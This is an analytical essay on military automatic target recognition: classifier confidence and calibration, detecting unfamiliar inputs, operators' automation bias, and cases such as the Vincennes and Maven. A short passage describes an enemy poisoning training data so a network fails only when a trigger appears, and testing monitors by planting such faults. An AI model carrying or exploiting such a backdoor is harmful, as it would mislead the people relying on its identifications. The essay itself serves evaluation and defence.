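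A classifier with a fixed list of labels seems to differ in kind from a person in two ways. It can't use a verbal warning about decoys or new paint, and its task doesn't include judging whether a vehicle may be attacked. Vision-language models have begun to blur the first difference. On the second, Jatho and Kroll are right that the scores are not comparable, because a score for naming vehicles doesn't measure how well a person or a machine chooses targets.

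I think a gunner's 90% and an algorithm's 95% at naming vehicles are comparable if both had the same vehicles to name, the same permitted answers, and the time and equipment each would have in the tank. The scores should also come with a list of which vehicles each got wrong, since an algorithm that is better on average may be worse on the one type that looks like a friendly tank.

The marks don't measure how well the gunner or Murray's algorithm would do elsewhere. In the experiment by Shankar and colleagues, people's accuracy fell by at most about one point on new photographs, while the networks' fell by five to eight. A drop of six points would put Murray's algorithm at 89%, just behind the gunner. The Army could measure the drop directly by having a different team photograph the same types of vehicle in another country, then testing both the gunner and the algorithm on the new cards without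 further training.

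## What a confidence score measures

If Murray's algorithm scored six points lower on cards from another country, the gunner could still use it fairly safely, as long as it gave its wrong answers low confidence scores. Jatho and Kroll's fourth premise, that the system still answers when none of its patterns applies, suggests that he can't count on this. Most classifiers attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer. An operator may well read 0.97 as a 97% chance that the vehicle is a T-72, but the way the software computes the number doesn't guarantee that this is correct.

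### How raw scores become percentages

The last layer of a typical classifier gives each class a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula then turns the raw scores z₁ to z_K into shares:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier knows three vehicles and gives an image the raw scores 5 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "tractor". The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The share for "tank" is 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%, and because it is the largest of the three, it is the confidence score.

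The shares always add up to 100%, so if the image shows a rocket launcher, which is not on the list, one of the three names must still get at least a third. The shares also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 give "tank" the same 97.6% as 5, 1 and 0, so a network can report high confidence even if all its raw scores were low.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that the confidence score measures which known class fits best, not whether any class fits well enough. They built classifiers for 50 types of aircraft, tested them on 50 other types, and accepted an answer only if its confidence passed a threshold. Some of the unknown aircraft received a confidence of at least 0.9. The system accepted 48% of these as known types when it used features from an older network, and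 87% when it used features from a newer, stronger one. The stronger features also raised the share of known aircraft that the system named correctly and accepted, from 10% to about 50%.

Confidence can also rise just because the raw scores get bigger. Doubling them to 10, 2 and 0 raises the share for "tank" from 97.6% to 99.96%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that this happens far from the training data in ReLU networks, a very common kind. At each step, such a network keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

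Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a larger and larger number eventually moves the image into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each raw score changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens without limit, and the top share approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every starting image, under a mild condition on the network.

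Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, which can't go that far because pixels have a maximum brightness. In their experiments, a network trained on ten classes of small photographs averaged 95% confidence on new photographs of the same classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters and 46% on noise. With ten classes, a network that recognised nothing in an image should ideally give each class 10%. The lower confidence on unfamiliar images gave some warning, but it was still much too high.

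### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Testers usually check this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

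Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images. It gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. It gives the other 200 with an average confidence of 0.60, and 65% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. The classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

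The result also depends on where testers draw the boundaries between bins, and it is unreliable for small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They therefore also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each class's share and its true value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class.

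Good calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. If half the vehicles in an area are tanks, software that labels every vehicle "tank, 50%" is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the images being classified, so a low ECE on summer images doesn't guarantee a low ECE on winter images.

The usual repair is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, T, before applying softmax, and choose the T that makes the correct labels of some held-out images most probable. With T = 2, the raw scores 5, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "tank" drops from 97.6% to 82.1%. The order of the classes stays the same, so scaling never changes which class the system picks. But the same T applies to every image, and engineers normally choose it using familiar images.

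### The Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

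Simpson found the second figure more worrying than the first. If 90% was the program's average confidence, its ECE was at least 0.65, because the ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. But he may have meant something looser, such as the success rate the developers had come to expect from the program. He didn't give the number of images or list the classes, so it is also unclear how much better than guessing 25% was. And since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, the test doesn't show how much each change mattered.

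Simpson blamed the people who supplied the wrong training data, not the algorithm, but the result would be the same for the operator. The test is a good example of the fourth premise.

### Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

For several years, research supported Simpson's worry. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident even on images like those they were trained on, and popularised temperature scaling as a remedy. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling often failed when the data differed even moderately from the training data.

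*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones on ImageNet photographs and found that the recent ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which puts its average confidence near 77% if it was underconfident throughout. On a new set of photographs, the ECE of the recent networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

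Part of this improvement came from two errors that happened to offset each other. If a network is underconfident on familiar images, a loss of accuracy on new images can bring its accuracy roughly into line with its confidence. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, and with it the room for accuracy to fall. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it left another recent network, EVA, worse calibrated on heavily distorted images than it was without scaling. An army that recalibrated a classifier on its own test range could therefore make the classifier's confidence scores less reliable abroad.

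Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or tissue dye. Models that started from a foundation model were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. For single models, choosing T on familiar images plus about a tenth as many photographs of unrelated textures also improved calibration under shift. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

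Overhead images gave much worse results. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image encoders on scenes such as farmland and cities, with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and ECE rose above 0.2 for all but one encoder. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Nearly all the calibration errors were toward overconfidence.

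Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were less well calibrated than those pretrained on everyday photographs, with an average ECE of 0.40 against 0.24 under medium cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear images didn't help, as the satellite-trained encoders' average went from 0.400 to 0.403. These encoders' internal representation of a scene changed less when clouds covered it, and Lehmann and colleagues suspect that this kept their confidence too high. The evidence for this link is a correlation across encoders that also differ in size and design.

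The ranking of the encoders changed too. Those best calibrated on clear images were hardly more likely than the others to be best calibrated under cloud, so a buyer couldn't have used good-weather results to pick a safe one.

These two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Hekler and colleagues tested complete networks on the kind of photographs the networks' developers had tuned them for, and warn that findings from such photographs transferred poorly to medical images. Lehmann and colleagues left the encoders unchanged, trained only a simple last layer, and used artificial clouds. Neither study used radar images of vehicles. It would be unwise to assume that a new ATR network is overconfident or that it isn't, and two products with the same accuracy may differ in this respect.

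### A good detector looking for something rare

In the earlier example of a supply road where only 2% of the vehicles were tanks, most "tank" labels were wrong although the classifier was no worse than in its test. A much better detector has the same problem if targets are rarer still. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 98% of targets and for 2% of other objects. If a share π of the candidates are targets, the share of alarms that are correct is

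0.98π / (0.98π + 0.02(1 − π))

| | Half the candidates are targets | One in 1,000 is a target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets among 100,000 candidates | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 49,000 | 98 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 98% | 4.7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. To make 90% of its alarms correct in the second column, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one object in 50 to about one in 9,200 without missing more targets.

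The same arithmetic applies to confidence scores. If half the training images showed targets, a calibrated score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. Where only one object in 1,000 is a target, dividing those odds by 999 gives about 1 to 20. A programmer can easily build in this correction, but it requires the local proportion of targets, which may be unknown in a war.

Checking with a second sensor helps more. If that sensor has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, an alarm from both raises the chance of a real target from 4.7% to 71%. But two sensors often make the same mistake. For example, a heated decoy with a metal skin could trigger both a thermal camera and a radar.

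### Detecting unfamiliar images

Developers can add a separate check for images unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution detection, instead of relying on the confidence score. One popular method feeds an image through the network, takes the list of numbers just before the last layer, and measures its distance to the nearest such list from a training image. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the image as unfamiliar.

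Researchers from the US Navy and Air Force tried this on radar images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicles, with so much random noise added that the pictures looked badly degraded. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of images like those in training, and examined four of the networks closely:

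| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated vehicles without the added noise | 48% to 92% |
| Real radar images of the same vehicles at similar angles | 16% to 32% |
| Real images from a much steeper angle | 82% to 96% |
| Photographs of household objects, or pure noise | 100% |

The detector flagged everything that was absurdly different from the training data, but for vehicles its flags were a poor guide to whether the network was right. The networks were more accurate on noise-free simulated images than on real ones, although the detector flagged far more of the simulated images. A clean image is unfamiliar to a network trained only on noisy ones, but it is also easier to classify. At the steep angle, the network with the most flags had the highest accuracy of the four. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments on digits and small photographs, distance from the training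 data was a useful warning, so the method's usefulness may depend heavily on the data and the training.

Hodge and colleagues make the same point about safety in general, that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. In their example, a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A detector might raise an alarm under a black ceiling, although the colour doesn't affect the task. They also describe near-novel inputs, which look like familiar ones but have a different meaning, as an open problem. In ATR, examples would be a new variant of a known tank or a lorry built on a familiar chassis, which are more likely to appear on a battlefield than household objects are.

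The base rate also matters. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a new type, a detector that flags every new type but also flags 1% of familiar vehicles will give about eleven warnings per 1,000 vehicles, and about ten of them will be false.

### Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

An open-set classifier can answer "none of these". In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022), from a project with the Army Research Laboratory, Safaei, VS and colleagues wrote that existing ATR algorithms assumed the same classes in training and in use. Their method, which adds a module for rejecting unknown classes, outperformed many earlier ones on a set of military images and a set of everyday photographs. For radar, *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists methods that apply a threshold to a score, check how well a model can reconstruct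 the image, or add new classes over time. It criticises them for neglecting the physics of radar reflections and generalising weakly.

Chen and colleagues propose a method that checks whether an image fits its predicted class well enough. It tests whether the image is close to that class's training examples, whether it is closer to them than to those of any other class, and whether most of its nearest neighbours belong to the class. The method uses the weakest of these results, so a strong result on one test can't make up for failing another. It combines that result with a measure of how far the image departs from the general pattern of the training data.

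| Images | Confident mistakes accepted: simple threshold | Confident mistakes accepted: new method | Known objects rejected: simple threshold | Known objects rejected: new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 44% | 20% | 24% | 41% |
| Aircraft | 87% | 7% | 48% | 70% |
| Difficult ImageNet classes | 76% | 34% | 26% | 24% |

"Confident mistakes" are unknown objects that the classifier labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. On aircraft, the new method let through very few of them, but it also rejected 70% of the aircraft it was supposed to recognise. It still did better than the alternatives when Chen and colleagues set every method to reject the same share of known objects. A commander who has to find air-defence launchers before they fire might reasonably prefer a system that rejects fewer launchers.

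Another approach is to train the network to give low confidence scores to unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them. For the network trained on ten classes of photographs, average confidence on new noise fell from 83% to 10%, the ideal value for ten classes. On house numbers it fell from 80% to 26%. On small photographs of other everyday objects and animals, the inputs most like the known classes, it stayed at 76%.

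### Ensembles and abstention

An ensemble is a group of networks whose answers the software averages. The networks should give similar answers on familiar images, because the training data constrain those answers, and different answers on strange images, which lowers the average confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining three networks improved calibration under shift, and they got their best overall results when they also started from foundation models.

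Lehmann and colleagues saw less benefit from ensembles. Theirs helped somewhat under medium cloud, but for one encoder the ensemble worsened calibration under the heaviest cloud. This may be because all five members used the same encoder and differed only in the last layer. Networks that have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on the grass in MSTAR, will also give the same wrong answers.

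Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud. On clear images, it tripled the ECE from about 0.036 to 0.108.

A system can use its confidence score to decide when to abstain. It answers if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise returns "unknown" or passes the image to a person. For a drone that has lost its link to its operator, abstaining would mean not attacking. Abstention works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, for example if they are all too high, as long as wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones.

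The ranking of answers by confidence also gets worse under shift. When Lehmann and colleagues set aside the least confident 10% of answers, the gain in accuracy shrank to nothing as conditions worsened. Some of that is arithmetic, because if only 15% of answers are right, discarding 10% of all answers raises accuracy to just 16.7%, even if every discarded answer is wrong. A better measure compares the ranking by confidence with a perfect ranking, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. The gap between the two rankings more than tripled under motion blur, from 0.045 to 0.148, even though accuracy under blur never fell below 47%. For about one image in ten across all the simulated conditions, the network's internal representation changed a lot but its wrong answer still had a confidence above 0.9, so no sensible threshold would have sent those images to an analyst.

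### Checks on facts the system already has

Some warnings can come from data outside the network. An aircraft has data on which sensor it is using, how steeply the sensor is looking down, its location and the date. Software can compare these with the records of the training data, as Shaya proposes for viewing angles missing from the reference library. In Simpson's test, a rule that compared the sensor and angle with those in training would have triggered a warning before the program classified any missiles.

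These checks require few resources, and a high confidence score from the network can't override them. They are also easy to explain to an operator, for whom "no training images from this angle" is more useful than a score of 0.71. However, they cover only what somebody recorded, and the flight data doesn't show a new paint scheme or a new type of vehicle. Strict rules also cause delays. If a system trained in one country refers every image from another to an analyst, it has no value there until someone has tested it and relaxed the rule.

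### Why no detector can certify every kind of novelty

Combining these methods makes sense because they fail in different ways. A rule about viewing angles can catch a steep view that the network classifies with too much confidence, and an open-set classifier may catch an unfamiliar vehicle seen from a normal angle. But no combination could justify certifying that the system will detect every case where its training doesn't apply.

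Testing a novelty detector requires unfamiliar examples. If a detector catches all of 300 unfamiliar vehicles, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such vehicles. This result applies only to vehicles drawn from the same source as the 300, which doesn't include an enemy's next design. Hodge and colleagues note that measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose, and that neural networks lack the theoretical guarantees that safety certification would need.

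An enemy who tampers with the training data can also train the network to malfunction only when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. The National Academies committee called testing for all possible triggers intractable. It recommended planting such a fault and checking whether the system's monitors detect it. This is a good test of the monitors, but it again covers only the faults that the testers plant.

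Every detector of this kind also has a more basic limit, unrelated to testing. It computes its warning from the image and whatever else the system has recorded, so it must treat two situations alike if they produce the same data. A decoy that matches a real tank on every onboard sensor will get the tank's score and no warning, however good the software is, and so will a captured tank that its captors have just begun to use.

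## How operators respond to machine identifications

When the software gives a decoy the same score as a real tank, the gunner is the only remaining check. Jatho and Kroll doubt that he will be a reliable one. They imagine a system that is right 98% of the time and a trained person who is right 88% of the time on the same scenarios. They ask whether a gunner under fire would question the system or "simply pull the trigger", and whether its higher average accuracy makes it more accurate in the situation he faces.

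An operator can make two kinds of error. **Automation bias** is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and **algorithm aversion** is rejecting the advice when it is right. An operator can avoid the first error by always overruling the machine, or the second by always deferring to it, so neither error rate alone is enough to judge an operator.

### When a gunner should overrule a better machine

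Suppose friendly and enemy vehicles are equally common, the gunner decides before he sees the machine's answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 1,000 vehicles, they would get the following numbers right and wrong:

| | Gunner right | Gunner wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right | 862 | 118 |
| Machine wrong | 18 | 2 |

The gunner and the machine disagree about 136 of the 1,000 vehicles, and the machine is right about 118 of those, or 87%. If the gunner knows only how accurate he and the machine are on average, he should always accept the machine's answer, which gets 980 vehicles right. If he overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, the total drops to about 955. If he always knew when to overrule it, the total would rise to 998, so his check can correct at most 18 errors per 1,000 vehicles, while a bad check can add many more.

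The operator has good reason to overrule the machine if he knows something about the particular case. His 88% accuracy is an average over easy and hard views, and at 300 metres in good light he may be more than 98% sure of what he sees. The machine may also be working in conditions it wasn't tested in. If snow cuts its accuracy to 60% and his to 80%, he will be right in 73% of their disagreements. But he can take this into account only if somebody has told him that the machine's 98% accuracy came from tests without snow.

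Accepting the machine's label also doesn't commit the operator to firing. When the machine labels a vehicle an enemy and he judges it friendly, there is still about a 13% chance that he is right. If he considers killing friendly soldiers more than about seven times as bad as letting an enemy vehicle go, he should hold his fire, even though the machine is probably right.

### The aircraft experiments

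In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how far people follow such advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.

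After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their minds. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It was described either as one that "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as one still in testing and training. The recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect. In a control condition, participants received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

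People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the chance of a change after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as aversion among people who know nothing about AI and overconfidence among those who know a little. People who had done better during practice changed their answers less often.

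However, many participants had little skill of their own. On average, they got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, where guessing would give 2.5, even though those rounds had no time limit and no hidden features. Someone who can barely do a task isn't obviously biased for accepting advice from a source described as extensively tested.

The comparison with future officers is more relevant to Murray's gunner. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

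| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, from the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer, from the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| … when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| … when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| … when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| … when the adviser was a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

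Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

The two pairs of overall rates can't be measuring the same thing. The higher pair, 14% and 23%, is the share of all rounds with advice in which the final answer differed from the first. Kahn and colleagues don't define the lower pair, 4.6% and 8.5%, separately. Including the control rounds would reduce the public's 23% only to about 20%, so it can't explain the gap. The lower rates may include only changes towards wrong advice, since about half the advice was wrong, but this is a guess. The ratio between 8.5% and 4.6% is therefore safer to use than either figure.

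To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the modelled rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after accounting for sex, age, practice scores and AI background.

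The reported rates of algorithm aversion were nearly equal, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but these figures are doubtful. The number of rounds used to calculate them matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If those rounds were included, a cadet who was right, received advice that agreed with him and kept his answer would count as averse to algorithms. The similar rates would then not show that the two groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice.

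"Confidence" in these experiments meant the description of the adviser's testing, not a number attached to each answer. Cadets were reasonable to trust a tested adviser more, but this couldn't improve their accuracy because the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. Their greater trust also doesn't show that they would respond well to a confidence score such as 0.97.

The study also doesn't show why the cadets did better. Military training may have helped, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets were also volunteers from one country, and 293 of the 529 people invited did not complete the survey. The study left out errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An analyst who looks only at Maven's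 yellow boxes makes that error whenever the software misses a tank.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Older experiments on combat identification tested whether information about a machine's reliability helps people use it. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

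Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a different kind of aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). A soldier's device sends a signal to a possible target, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In a simulation with 24 participants, they varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

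The two results are compatible. A reliability figure gives people a reason to trust a good aid more and a poor one less, whereas an explanation of errors can make any aid seem more trustworthy. But the experiment by Wang and colleagues was small. A reliability figure is also an average, like the 98% in Jatho and Kroll's example, so operators can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

A gunner might use a machine's confidence score by overruling the machine whenever his own confidence is higher. This works only if his confidence is independent of the machine's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict other people's incomes in 40 tasks alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and 40 alone again. Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it in the last 40 tasks. Immediate feedback on whether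 answers were correct reduced the effect, but a gunner who drives on after firing may never learn whether the identification was correct.

The machine's confidence score can also be least useful when the operator disagrees with the machine, which is when he needs it most. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in competitions with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then chose a final answer. The teams did better with the AIs than people or AIs did alone. But when the people and an AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence worked about as well as tossing a coin.

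On the whole, these players trusted the AIs slightly too little. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. They were especially reluctant to switch when one of the two AIs agreed with their wrong first answer, failing to take the right answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. A gunner with two classifiers could have the same problem, particularly if both learned the same shortcut.

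Answering quiz questions is very different from identifying tanks, and these agents used language models from 2024 and 2025. The players also learned quickly whether they had been right, and their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% during the game.

### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their data to the crew.

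Jatho and Kroll use the case to show how automation can confuse people. On their account, Aegis reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter. When someone asked about the old number, an operator correctly described a descending fighter, which contributed to the decision to fire at the airliner. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

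The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports part of the second account. Aegis's data on the airliner were sound. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the investigation found that the crew misread the aircraft's speed, bearing and transponder signals and concluded that it could be a fighter preparing to attack. Aegis displayed measurements, and the crew identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14. The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had not labeled the aircraft a civilian airliner and the crew had no correct label to overrule.

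The track-number mix-up also appears to be real. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Aegis merged its own track of the airliner, number 4474, with track 4131 from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain of the Vincennes asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Dotterway's 1992 thesis, available from The Black Vault, analysed the inquiry's data and supported this explanation.

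The reused number can explain a false report of a descent, but not why the crew took the aircraft for an F-14. They had already done so after an operator reported a military transponder code. The inquiry suggested that stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack played a major part. So Kahn and colleagues are right that the machine's data were correct, and Jatho and Kroll describe a probable contributing cause but not the main one.

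The clearest example of misplaced trust in a machine comes from the other ship, the Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, watched the contact climb steadily, saw no electronic emissions typical of an F-14 and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes' Aegis radar gave a better picture than his own equipment. Jatho and Kroll expect operators to react the same way to systems that combine many sensors, since they may assume that whoever has more data must be right.

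After the inquiry, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give their operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Modifying the displays treats the accident as partly a design problem, which seems right whichever explanation of the descent is correct.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If an organisation teaches crews to trust the machine, a crew member who follows a wrong identification may be doing what he was trained to do, and choosing less trusting crew members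 would then do little good.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Laboratory studies can't show whether machine identifications lead to more wrongful deaths in war. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked for evidence in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts:

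| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The evidence that the share of strikes harming civilians changed is also statistically weak. If the share rose from 9 strikes in 64 to 31 in 153, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

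Maven could have contributed to the rise in strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the rise began before Maven arrived. Amnesty International's figures, reported by the Mail & Guardian, show 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. In early 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

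The analysis can't separate Maven's effects from those of these changes, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It is also unclear how much analysts in Somalia used the software, since Manson says those who received the early algorithms soon gave them up. The casualty counts are disputed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids.

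The figures are only weak evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because the looser rules could have caused the harm and could equally have hidden a benefit. A better study would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. The Pentagon could do this with its own records if they include what the software marked and what the operator did next.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows why those details matter. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

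If the survivor's account is true, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly decided that it was a threat. The detection may have influenced them, since a vehicle that suddenly appears on a screen during a raid looks suspicious. But the published accounts don't show what the commander saw or asked. Calling this automation bias would require evidence that he accepted a machine's assessment of the threat, and there is no sign that Maven produced one.

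### Rules of practice and how well tested they are

The evidence supports four rules for using ATR with a person in the loop, though some much better than others.

The gunner should make his own identification before he sees the machine's, so that his answer is independent. Horowitz and Kahn, and Gor and colleagues, used this order but didn't compare it with showing the advice first, so their results don't prove that it is better. Outside the military, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made such a comparison. It found that designs that force people to think, including one that requires them to answer before seeing the AI's advice, reduced reliance on wrong advice, though people liked these designs less.

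Judging first could also slow the loss of skill that Jatho and Kroll expect when gunners no longer identify vehicles unaided, although none of these studies tested this. It takes time, which a tank crew under fire may not have. It also doesn't work when the software searches thousands of square kilometres, because the analyst looks only where the software has marked something. A better safeguard there is for analysts to check a random sample of the unmarked images, which would reveal errors of omission.

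The display should state the tested conditions beside the score, for example "0.97, tested in summer, no tests in snow". The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports telling people how reliable an aid is, and the cadets responded to a description of testing, but neither study tested this display. The wording should be specific, because the students in Dzindolet's study trusted a poor aid more once they had a general explanation for its mistakes. A warning that "accuracy may fall in bad weather" could also increase trust in a poor aid, whereas "40% correct in snow" is hard to misread as reassurance.

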